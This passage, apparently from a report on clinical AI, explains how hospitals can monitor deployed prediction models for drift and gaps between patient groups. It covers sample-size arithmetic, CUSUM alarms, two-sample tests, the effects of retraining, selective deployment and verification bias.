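A trial also needs to be far larger to compare an effect between groups than to measure it overall. If two groups each make up half of the patients, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate because it uses half the data. These variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. If one group has only 10% of the patients, the difference has about 11 times the variance (1/0.1 + 1/0.9). The CONCERN trial would have needed about 680,000 hospital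 stays to measure a difference for such a group as precisely as it measured the overall effect. Few trials will ever be that large, so evidence about small groups will have to come from combining several trials or from deliberately recruiting more patients from those groups.

### Whether warnings help at all

CONCERN's results are better than those of most warning systems. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews from August 2026, found inconsistent effects on cardiac arrest. Some before-and-after studies reported fewer arrests after hospitals introduced a score, while others reported no change or an increase. Studies of this kind do not prove that the score caused a change in either direction. Randomized trials showed no consistent reduction in cardiac arrests and little or no effect on length of stay. Many of these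 scores are simple sums of vital signs, so the results may not apply to newer models.

There is less evidence from poorer countries. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries*, a review from June 2026, found only five suitable studies, and none of them showed a statistically significant fall in deaths. The reviewers attribute this largely to problems in responding to the warnings. Identifying a patient who is getting worse helps little if the ward has too few nurses to respond. Within a rich country too, if under-represented patients are concentrated in understaffed hospitals, a model with equal sensitivity for every group could still prevent fewer deaths among them.

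## Monitoring a live model group by group

Monitoring is the repeated checking of a deployed model's inputs, errors, uses and consequences, whereas an audit or a trial describes how the model performed during one period. Hospitals need monitoring because of drift, a change over time in the patients, records or outcomes that alters how well a model performs. Drift can be sudden. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, after which staff temporarily switched it off. Drift can also be slow and affect one group much more than the rest.

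Stanford Health Care uses a three-part monitoring framework that Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) set out in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. "System integrity" covers whether the software runs without errors and whether changes to the hospital's other computer systems have affected it. "Performance" covers whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes, and "impact" covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. Each tool has a written plan that names the measures, the review dates, the person who must act when a measure changes, and the action to take.

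A plan of this kind can also cover a single group of patients. Here is an invented example:

| Measure for the group | Reviewed | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records with a missing lab result | Weekly | IT team | Repair the data feed |
| Share of patients flagged | Monthly | Data scientist | Check whether the patients or the records have changed |
| Sensitivity | Monthly | Senior doctor | Order an investigation, and have nurses check unflagged patients in the meantime |
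| Share of flagged patients who got the follow-up | Quarterly | Clinic manager | Find out what prevented it |

This work takes staff time, and Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a problem for health systems with few resources. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and one of the framework's developers, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

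### From a logged score to a comparison

To monitor a model, the hospital first logs each score when the model produces it, along with the time, the inputs, the model version and the threshold. It can't rely on recalculating the scores later, because records become more complete during a visit. In the emergency department experiment described earlier, fuller problem lists made the same model look considerably better.

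The log should also record whether staff saw each alert and what they did about it. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell whether a patient went without help because the model missed them or because someone dismissed the alert. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking the model's errors, the number of alerts, how often staff override them and how quickly staff respond.

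The hospital then defines the groups, preferably before launch, to avoid chance findings from comparing many groups afterward. Some groups do not appear in the records at all, which the next section discusses. The hospital also chooses which error to watch. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) matches the measure to the decision. It prioritizes the rate of missed cases for sepsis alerts and for planning care after discharge. For estimates of the risk of death, which doctors may use in conversations about end-of-life care, it prioritizes calibration because the doctor relies on the number itself.

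The next step is to wait for outcomes, which takes 30 days for surgical complications, 90 days for the suicide models described earlier, and up to ten years for a heart-risk score. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing and delayed outcomes among the main obstacles to real-time monitoring.

Staff can watch other signals in the meantime. If the share of a group's patients whom the model flags suddenly halves, a clinic may have changed how it codes a lab test. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes earlier work that used changes in a model's predictions to detect changes in how hospitals took images. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) presents a monitor that estimates a radiology model's uncertainty about each scan it checks for brain bleeding. These signals arrive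 early but do not prove that the model is wrong. A model can also be wrong about an unfamiliar group even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

Once outcomes are known, staff calculate the model's errors for each group and compare them with a baseline. The baseline can be the group's own past results, another group's current results or a fixed minimum standard. Comparing a group only with its own past won't reveal that a model has served the group badly from the first day.

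The measure also has to distinguish a worse model from a change in how many people fall ill. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a 2025 study of a tool used across the US veterans' health system, reports that the share of people whom the algorithm correctly flagged fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. That share would fall if either the algorithm got worse or fewer people had the outcome. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it is calculated only among people who had the outcome.

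### How long a small group takes to show a fall

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's patients fall ill and the model flags 800 of them. One group accounts for 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the model flags 40 of those. Among the next 1,000 cases, the group again accounts for 50, but the model flags only 30 of them. Its sensitivity for the group has fallen from 80% to 60%. If it performs as before on everyone else, it flags 790 cases in total, so overall sensitivity has fallen only from 80% to 79%.

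Monitoring the group separately makes the fall visible, but not immediately. If the group has five cases a month, the model will catch three or fewer of them in 26% of months even when its sensitivity is still 80%. The hospital has to collect enough cases to tell a real fall from bad luck. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of a given size (the power). The number of cases required is roughly

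n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. With 0.8 and 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.784 + 0.412 = 1.196. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives about 36 cases, or seven months' worth. Over those months the model misses about seven more people than it would have before. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Cases needed | Time at five cases a month |
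|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 3 months |
| 60% | 36 | 7 months |
| 70% | 137 | 2 years |
| 75% | 528 | 9 years |

A hospital that watched only overall sensitivity would need about 12,700 cases to detect the fall from 80% to 79%. At 100 cases a month, collecting that many would take more than ten years.

These figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If its estimate comes from the same small group, it needs about 82 cases from before the change and another 82 from after it, so it must wait 16 months instead of seven. Several hospitals that use the same model could pool their cases and finish sooner, though pooling would make a fault that affected only one of them harder to detect.

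Roy and colleagues compute the smallest gap that can be reliably detected with a given number of cases. They used simulated patients, so they knew which gaps were real. When they divided the patients by age, the smallest group had about 30 ill patients, enough to detect only a gap of 33 percentage points or more. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the gap they measured was smaller than the minimum they could reliably detect. They recommend reporting this minimum beside every result, so that readers don't conclude there is no gap when there are too few cases to tell.

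Simple alarm rules can also produce more false alarms for small groups than for large ones. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a 2026 guide for small and medium-sized companies, gives the example of an alert whenever accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% for everyone, and a hospital sees 50 patients a month from one group and 950 others. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 10 points in about 8% of months, or roughly one false alarm a year. With 500 patients in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

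### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a process has changed, and the same method works for a model. Staff plot a measure each month and investigate if it crosses a limit, commonly set at three standard deviations from its usual value. With five cases a month and a usual sensitivity of 80%, the standard deviation is 18 points, so the lower limit is about 26%. The chart would signal a drop only if the model caught one case or none. If sensitivity fell to 60%, this would happen in 9% of months, so the first alarm would take more than 11 months on average.

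The chart is slow because it treats each month separately, so a run of slightly bad months doesn't trigger an alarm. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small excesses until the total crosses a limit. In this example, staff could add 2 points for each case the model misses and subtract 1 for each case it catches, never letting the total go below zero. At 80% sensitivity, the average change per case is (0.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.4, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 60%, the average is (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1) = +0.2, so the total climbs.

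The hospital still has to choose the limit. A low limit detects a real fall sooner but produces more false alarms:

| Limit | Average time to detect the fall to 60% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 15 cases (3 months) | 91 cases (1½ years) |
| 8 points | 23 cases (5 months) | 254 cases (4 years) |
| 10 points | 32 cases (6 months) | 658 cases (11 years) |

With a limit of 10, CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the control chart, but it detects the fall in roughly half the time. The model misses about three more patients before the alarm than with a limit of 6, but the hospital avoids a needless investigation every year and a half for each group it monitors. With ten groups, a limit of 6 would produce a false alarm about every two months.

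#### A test on simulated patients

Roy and colleagues applied CUSUM to the gap in error rates between two groups. One group was on Medicaid or had no insurance and made up about 30% of the patients, and the other had commercial insurance. The gap was the difference in sensitivity or the difference in false positive rate, whichever was larger. After each batch of 1,200 patients, the software updated the total:

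new total = old total + (current gap − usual gap) − 0.005

The total could not go below zero. The usual gap came from eight batches in which nothing had changed. The 0.005 was slack that stopped tiny excesses from building up. The researchers then lowered the scores of ill patients in the poorer group, starting at the 20th batch, and counted how often the alarm followed. They did this for 16 diseases in three simulated populations, for a total of 48 runs. They set the alarm limit at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap before the change.

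| Limit | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 |

At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 more patients before the alarm. The average understates the delay because it leaves out the runs in which no alarm came.

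All 27 false alarms at the middle setting came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. In the second population, the gap had fluctuated more before the change, so the rule set a higher limit there, even though the change was already hardest to see. A hospital that uses another hospital's limit could therefore get constant false alarms or miss a real change. Three populations are too few to show how common this is, but the mechanism is simple enough that hospitals should set limits using their own data and reset them when their patient population changes. The monitored group was also large, and the gap would fluctuate much more for a group with 5% of the patients.

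Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, compared the difference between groups in the share of people flagged with a fixed limit instead of the usual gap. A running total grew whenever the difference exceeded 10 percentage points plus a small slack. In a simulation, this monitor could distinguish models that had never met the 10-point standard from models that met it at first and later got worse. Unlike a comparison with past results, it would therefore catch a model that was unfair from the start.

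### Two-sample tests

CUSUM follows one number over time. Two-sample tests instead compare a set of records from before deployment with a set from after it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose these tests in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, arguing that current practice is too haphazard. The hospital starts by assuming that both sets come from the same population. It treats a change as real if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time under that assumption.

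The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single measurement, such as age, between two sets of patients. Staff find the age at which the share of younger patients differs most between the sets. That difference counts as a change if it exceeds about 6 percentage points with 1,000 patients in each set, or about 27 points with 50 in each. Other tests compare many measurements at once but can require far more records to detect a change.

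Under the proposed procedure, the hospital first tests whether the inputs, or the link between inputs and outcomes, have changed. If it finds a change, it tests whether the model performs worse, and then looks for the groups affected. Testing the inputs requires no outcomes, so the hospital can use data from every patient, not only those who fall ill. If a tenth of the patients in the example group fall ill, the hospital gets 50 sets of inputs a month from that group, but only five cases.

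The hospital should also run the tests within each group, without waiting for the first test to find a change among all patients, because that test can miss a change in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the share of its members under 60 rises by 40 points, the share across the whole hospital rises by only 2 points. The test would probably miss that rise even with 1,000 patients in each set.

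For performance, Dolin and colleagues test whether the fall exceeds a tolerated amount. Allowing this tolerance can delay detection considerably. A test that looks only for falls would need about 29 cases to detect the drop from 80% to 60% with no tolerance, but about 57 if the hospital tolerated a fall of 5 points.

They also propose a test for errors that move from one kind of patient to another. Suppose the model misses ten more cases in the small group and ten fewer among everyone else, so overall sensitivity remains 80%. The test can still detect that the errors now fall on different people if staff mark each prediction as right or wrong and compare these marks together with the patients' characteristics. Software could then search for the group with the largest fall in performance. The worst result among hundreds of possible groups will partly reflect chance, so the hospital would need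 to confirm it on new patients.

#### What the tests assume

The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the records within each period are independent. Hospital records often are not, because the same patient may return several times or an outbreak may fill a ward with similar cases. A thousand such records contain less information than a thousand independent ones, so false alarms become more common.

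The tests also work less well when several things change at once. Testing for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes assumes that the inputs have stayed the same, and interpreting a change in inputs assumes that the link has stayed the same. In a real hospital, both can change together, as when a new clinic brings in different patients and treats them differently. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge this and list telling the causes apart as an unsolved problem.

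The 5% false-alarm rate also applies only to a single test, so a hospital that ran a separate test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many tests, but with stricter control, problems in small groups take longer to detect.

Another problem is that these tests count a model as sound unless the data show otherwise. If the model catches 29 of a group's 36 cases, or 81%, there is no alarm, even though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The hospital has not shown that the model still works for the group, so it would be more accurate to report the group's status as unknown.

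### Ten years of operations on US veterans

The most direct evidence on how gaps between groups change over time comes from Davis and colleagues' study of 1.74 million operations at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They built models like the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The researchers call a change over time in the gap between groups "fairness drift".

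The study compared an unchanged version of each model with one that software monitored and adjusted. The software tracked calibration across all patients and adjusted the scores whenever calibration worsened, which happened two to six times depending on the outcome being predicted. Neither the monitoring nor the adjustment took account of groups, which matches common practice.

The unchanged pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but accuracy fell further for Black patients. Adjusting the model raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. By contrast, the readmission model got worse at about the same rate for both groups.

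Women started with higher accuracy than men in all three models, but their sensitivity was 14 points lower for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. This pattern is partly expected when a group has fewer complications and everyone has the same threshold. Over the decade, the accuracy gap widened in all three unchanged models. Adjustment brought the gap back almost to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and had no clear effect for pneumonia.

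The pneumonia model shows why a hospital should monitor calibration for each group as well as the gap between groups. Calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed without either group benefiting. The adjustments then helped men more than women. The gap returned to about its original size, but this was a better result because men's predictions had improved. Men had 91% of the operations, so an adjustment that fits the whole population mostly fits men.

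An update can also improve one measure and worsen another. The adjusted readmission model was well calibrated again, but its sensitivity fell below the 2013 level, probably because readmissions had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations. The updates therefore lowered patients' scores, and fewer patients reached the 8.8% threshold.

Even with this many records, Davis and colleagues could not track patients who were neither Black nor white. Native American patients had 11,396 operations over the test period, or about 290 a quarter. At the average rates for all patients, that means about seven cases of pneumonia and three deaths a quarter. Collecting 36 cases would take more than a year for pneumonia and three years for deaths.

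The study was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without formally correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance cutoff than usual. Nobody used these models to treat patients, so the results don't capture any drift that a model causes by changing care.

### After an alarm

Staff first need to find out what changed. The data feed is a sensible place to start, because a broken link to one clinic's laboratory can harm one group and is easy to repair. They can then check whether the patients, the treatments or the way doctors record the outcome has changed.

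Automated diagnosis can mislead staff if it examines the wrong inputs. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a gap came from the model's inputs or from wrong labels. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when given the relevant inputs to examine. When given unrelated inputs, it reported no material gap in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the gap to wrong labels in the other 12, although the model's inputs had caused the gap in every run. Staff should record which inputs they examined, because a finding of no gap means little without that information.

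Recalibrating means adjusting the scores so that they match observed risk again. It involves estimating only one or two numbers per group, so it needs far fewer records than building a new model, but it is still imprecise for small groups. If 36 of 360 patients have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for their average risk runs from about 7% to 14%, which could put them on either side of a threshold.

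Adjusting a group's threshold changes which patients the model flags but not their scores. A lower threshold can restore sensitivity if the model still ranks the group's patients well but scores them all too low. If the ranking has worsened, lowering the threshold will mostly add false alarms.

Roy and colleagues compared the two repairs in 48 simulated runs. Recalibrating each group improved calibration in 33 runs, but it narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. When they also set separate thresholds, the gap narrowed in every run, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22. The thresholds were chosen to minimize that gap, so the result doesn't show that they are the better repair in general. Closing a gap in sensitivity can mean treating people who should not be treated, as in the earlier example with two calibrated scores.

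Narla tested separate thresholds for each group on real data from lending, criminal justice, education and health care. The thresholds narrowed the gap between groups in the share of people flagged in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was initially large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was already small. In the other five large-gap cases, the failure disappeared when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data the model had not trained on. Hospitals that set thresholds for small groups probably need both precautions.

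**Retraining** fits the model again on newer records. It can help when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, but a group that is still 5% of the records will have no more influence on the new model than on the old one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* warns that retraining too often can make a model unstable, while retraining too rarely lets it decay. Dolin and colleagues advise against relying on continuous retraining in medicine because the model may follow random fluctuations, which could widen the gap for under-represented groups, and because a constantly changing model is hard to audit. After any of these repairs, the hospital should repeat its checks for every group, since the veterans' study found that an update can help one group more than another.

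Restricting or withdrawing the model makes sense when the hospital cannot repair it quickly and the errors are serious. The choice depends on how patients would fare without the model. Suppose its sensitivity for a group has fallen to 60%. Withdrawing it would increase missed cases in that group if doctors working alone would catch 50% of cases, but reduce them if doctors would catch 70%.

### Offering a tool only to the groups it serves well

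Restricting a model to some groups is controversial, especially when the excluded group is already disadvantaged. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares three policies for a model that works poorly for an under-represented group. A developer can delay the model until it works for everyone, release it for everyone despite the risk, or release it only for the groups it works well for. The paper calls the last option selective deployment and defends it in some cases.

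Vandersluis and Savulescu's first example is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare with different treatments. It was built on the records of almost a million women. There is about one male patient for every 100 women, and hormonal differences make it unsafe to assume that predictions for women apply to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that offering the model only to women leaves men no worse off, while using it on men could lead to the wrong treatment. Withholding it from women would make the sexes more equal without helping men, which philosophers call "levelling down".

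Most of the paper deals with a harder case, skin cancer. An early version of the model behind Google's DermAssist app had 46 images of the darkest skin type among 16,530 training images, and one among 4,146 validation images. Melanoma is rarer in people with dark skin, but poor access to care and past abuses in research may also have limited the data. Nobody has published how well the app works in practice, so Vandersluis and Savulescu treat the case as hypothetical. They would offer the app to everyone, and state its accuracy for each group, if it did dark-skinned people more good than harm. Otherwise, they would offer it only to light-skinned people for now. Developers would then have to explain the exclusion openly and gather the missing data urgently, and the excluded patients would need easier access to doctors.

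*Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Vandersluis, considers how a hospital could do this in practice. The patients a model fails may not fit categories such as sex or ethnicity, so software can instead look for patients who differ from those in the training data, or whose predictions are highly uncertain, and send them to a clinician. But this software may fail on the same unfamiliar patients as the model, so Goetz and colleagues want a human involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. They also warn that the selection could consistently exclude people who are already marginalized.

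Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) replied in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* that the benefit to the favored group is often unproven too. Developers usually measure it on test data, under better conditions than a clinic offers. A hospital may therefore accept an unequal service for a benefit that never appears. Gallifant and colleagues want a silent period before launch, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the scores, followed by continuous monitoring. They do not rule out selective deployment, but they think nobody can judge it properly without this evidence.

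Vandersluis and Savulescu concede another objection, that companies might build only the cheaper "majority" version and make vague promises about the rest, so they want regulators to enforce a timetable. They also limit their argument mainly to rare conditions, where data are hard to collect, and say that diabetes and heart disease need separate study. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, a 2026 paper about exporting models to poorer countries, argues that the deeper solution is to include the missing populations in the data, the testing and the decisions about whether a model is ready. In *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) propose "mitigated deployment" as an alternative to excluding groups.

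The argument against levelling down is strong when the excluded group's care stays as good as it was, but using the model can make that care worse. If a hospital moves staff to follow up the model's alerts, or gives scarce appointments to people with high scores, the excluded patients lose staff time or appointments they had before. A hospital that excludes a group from the model therefore needs to monitor that group's care as well.

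The hospital can also keep scoring the excluded patients silently to gather the evidence needed to end the exclusion. This extends the proposal of Gallifant and colleagues beyond the launch. If the model's true sensitivity for the group were 80%, the hospital would need about 119 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 70%. At five cases a month, that would take about two years.

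## Harms that monitoring can miss

The calculations in the last section assume that a hospital's log correctly records who fell ill, who belonged to which group and who needed care. If the log is wrong, collecting more cases makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

A correct alert can look like a false alarm. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the records show a flagged patient who stayed well. The size of this distortion differs between groups if staff respond better to one group's alerts. In this made-up example, the model is equally good for both groups, but staff save four times as many of the flagged patients in group A:

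| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without help | 50 | 50 |
| ...whom the model flags | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged patients whom staff save | 20 | 5 |
| Deteriorations in the records | 30 | 45 |
| ...that the model had flagged | 20 | 35 |
| **Sensitivity in the records** | 67% | 78% |
| **True sensitivity** | 80% | 80% |

The problem is that flagged patients in group B get less help. Because this makes the model look better for group B, someone monitoring sensitivity would conclude instead that the model works worse for group A.

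Harm can also make a model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the people who would benefit most.

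Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the center treated everyone, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because growth rate now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

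van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no freak result, at least in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no fact and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. If a treatment helps everybody and a hospital starts withholding it from people with a poor predicted outlook, those people are harmed and the AUC never falls. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, it sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The reverse also happens. A hospital that used to treat nobody and now successfully treats high-risk patients can see the AUC fall, and might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

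A group with a history of poor care is especially vulnerable to self-fulfilling predictions. Its past outcomes are worse, so an accurate model predicts worse outcomes for it. If doctors then reserve a scarce treatment for patients with a good outlook, the group gets less of it and its outcomes confirm the prediction. Doctors already use some scores this way in small cell lung cancer, to avoid burdening patients who have a poor outlook with treatment they expect to be futile.

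Calibration reveals more than AUC here. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients, because either doctors' decisions stayed the same or their changes to treatment had no effect. So a hospital should not take steady calibration as proof of success. If nothing else has changed, survival below the prediction in the group whose treatment changed suggests harm, and survival above it suggests benefit.

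#### Retraining on altered records

Successful alerts can also make the next version of a model worse. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 40% risk of death, and alerts allow staff to prevent half of those deaths. The death rate for these patients in newer records will be 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, a model retrained on those records will stop flagging such patients, staff will stop intervening, and the risk will return to 40%. The harm could be greatest for groups whose patients staff had been saving most often.

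In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate retraining a model after staff had acted on its predictions. They changed some recorded outcomes to reflect those simulated actions. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

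Using one predictive model can make another less accurate. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained on records made while a model for predicting kidney injury was in use, since preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When the two models were used at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity dropped from 0.44 to 0.27 even when alerts prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. But the simulation also assumed that staff gave less attention to patients predicted to survive, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have survived died as a result.

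That assumption probably matters a lot. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model, a 5% success rate prevents about 45 deaths, while the assumed neglect causes about 40. Those 40 patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more patients to find people like them. The neglect may therefore contribute as much to the fall in specificity as the successful alerts do.

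Vaid and colleagues tried telling the new model whether staff had acted on a prediction, and tried leaving patients out of the training data if staff had acted on their predictions. Neither repair fully restored performance. Both require the hospital to record what staff did after each alert, which many hospitals may not do. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers advise developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at every site before using it there.

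A model can distort its own inputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a January 2026 paper, warns of feedback loops in models that use staff actions, such as checks of vital signs, as inputs. If a high score makes nurses check a patient more often, the extra checks can raise the score further.

#### Randomized and staggered use

The surest remedy is to compare patients with similar patients whose care the model did not influence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomized trials like CONCERN's. In a stepped-wedge trial, a staggered version, every ward eventually gets the tool, in random order, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a plan for such a trial.

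Adding a comparison group can change whether a tool appears to work. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the before-and-after estimate suggested that CHARTwatch reduced deaths, but the estimate that also used comparison wards was imprecise and compatible with no effect. The randomized and staggered studies in the review had mixed results. One reported fewer deaths with a sepsis monitor, and another found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

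A hospital can also keep a permanent "hold-out" set of patients who get usual care whatever the model predicts, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. The model doesn't affect these patients' outcomes, so developers can use them for both monitoring and retraining. This is difficult in practice, and it is ethically difficult because staff would be ignoring a warning that someone might die. The ethical objection is weaker if nobody yet knows whether the warnings help.

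Small groups again make this expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to people at random and comparing the outcomes. They estimate the number needed in each arm as

n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the shares of people who have the outcome after each prediction. If the shares are 15% and 10%, n is 336. That gives only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance takes about 690 people in each arm. For a group with 5% of the patients, the hospital would have to randomize about 27,600 people in total. Giving sick people random predictions would be dangerous, so a hospital would more sensibly randomize whether staff see the real one, but the arithmetic is the same.

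Repeating a trial after every model update is rarely feasible. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses an old trial to calculate a range for the new model's effect. In the simplest version, patients for whom the old and new models agree would have had the same outcome under either. If the models agree on 90% of patients and nothing is known about the rest, the new survival rate could lie anywhere in a 10-percentage-point range.

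Zhang and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that doctors follow a model more closely for the kinds of patient it predicts well. Data from the old trial can contradict these assumptions but cannot prove them. The method also requires that predictions do not change the true answer, so it suits diagnosis better than forecasts of events that treatment can prevent. So far they have shown it working only in a simulation.

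#### Causal analysis without a trial

Hospitals that cannot randomize can try to correct statistically for the effect of treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Suppose the model flags 100 people from one group, and doctors give 80 of them a follow-up appointment. Eight of the 20 who get no appointment return to hospital. If those 20 are otherwise like the other 80, each can stand for five people, so about 40 of the 100 would have returned without follow-up.

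This correction, called inverse probability weighting, fails if doctors follow the model too closely. If 99 of the 100 patients got appointments, the one who didn't would have to represent all 100. The correction also fails if the records omit why some patients got no appointment. If the 20 without appointments had no transport, they may already have been at higher risk, and the hospital would wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

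Feng and colleagues tested several versions of CUSUM in simulations. The version that ignored treatment raised the alarm fastest when the model got worse for everyone, but was sometimes the slowest when the model got worse for one subgroup. Among the versions that corrected for treatment, the one that checked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup was the most sensitive. Randomizing follow-up sped up detection only when the change affected people who got an appointment, a group that was small without randomization. It slowed detection when the change affected people who didn't get one.

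*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, an April 2026 paper, recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers plan an ideal randomized trial and then copy it as closely as they can with existing records. The plan includes who can join, what staff do after an alert and when follow-up starts. This method avoids some common mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for treated and untreated patients, but it cannot supply facts that nobody recorded.

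### Illness that nobody tests for

A hospital cannot count a missed case if it never finds out that the patient was ill. Suppose two groups each have 100 true cases of a disease. Doctors test 90 of the cases in group A and 50 in group B. The model flags 80% of the tested cases and none of the untested ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases that doctors test | 90 | 50 |
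| Cases that the model flags | 72 | 40 |
| Missed cases in the log | 18 | 10 |
| All missed cases | 28 | 60 |
| **Sensitivity in the log** | 80% | 80% |
| **True sensitivity** | 72% | 40% |

The log shows equal sensitivity, and even shows fewer missed cases in group B, where the model actually misses more than twice as many.

From the log alone, the model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 90% in group B and from 72% to 82% in group A. The lowest figures assume that it flagged none of the untested cases. If it flagged 80% of them too, its true sensitivity would be 80% in both groups. Something close to the worst case is plausible if the model learned from records that label untested patients as healthy, because it may then give low scores to the kinds of patients doctors don't test.

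A live model can make this worse by influencing who gets a test. Suppose 100 patients have the condition and the model flags 60 of them. If doctors test all 60 but only 10 of the other 40, the sensitivity calculated from the log will be 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Feng and colleagues trace this problem, called verification bias, to 1983 work on diagnostic tests.

#### When under-testing creates a gap

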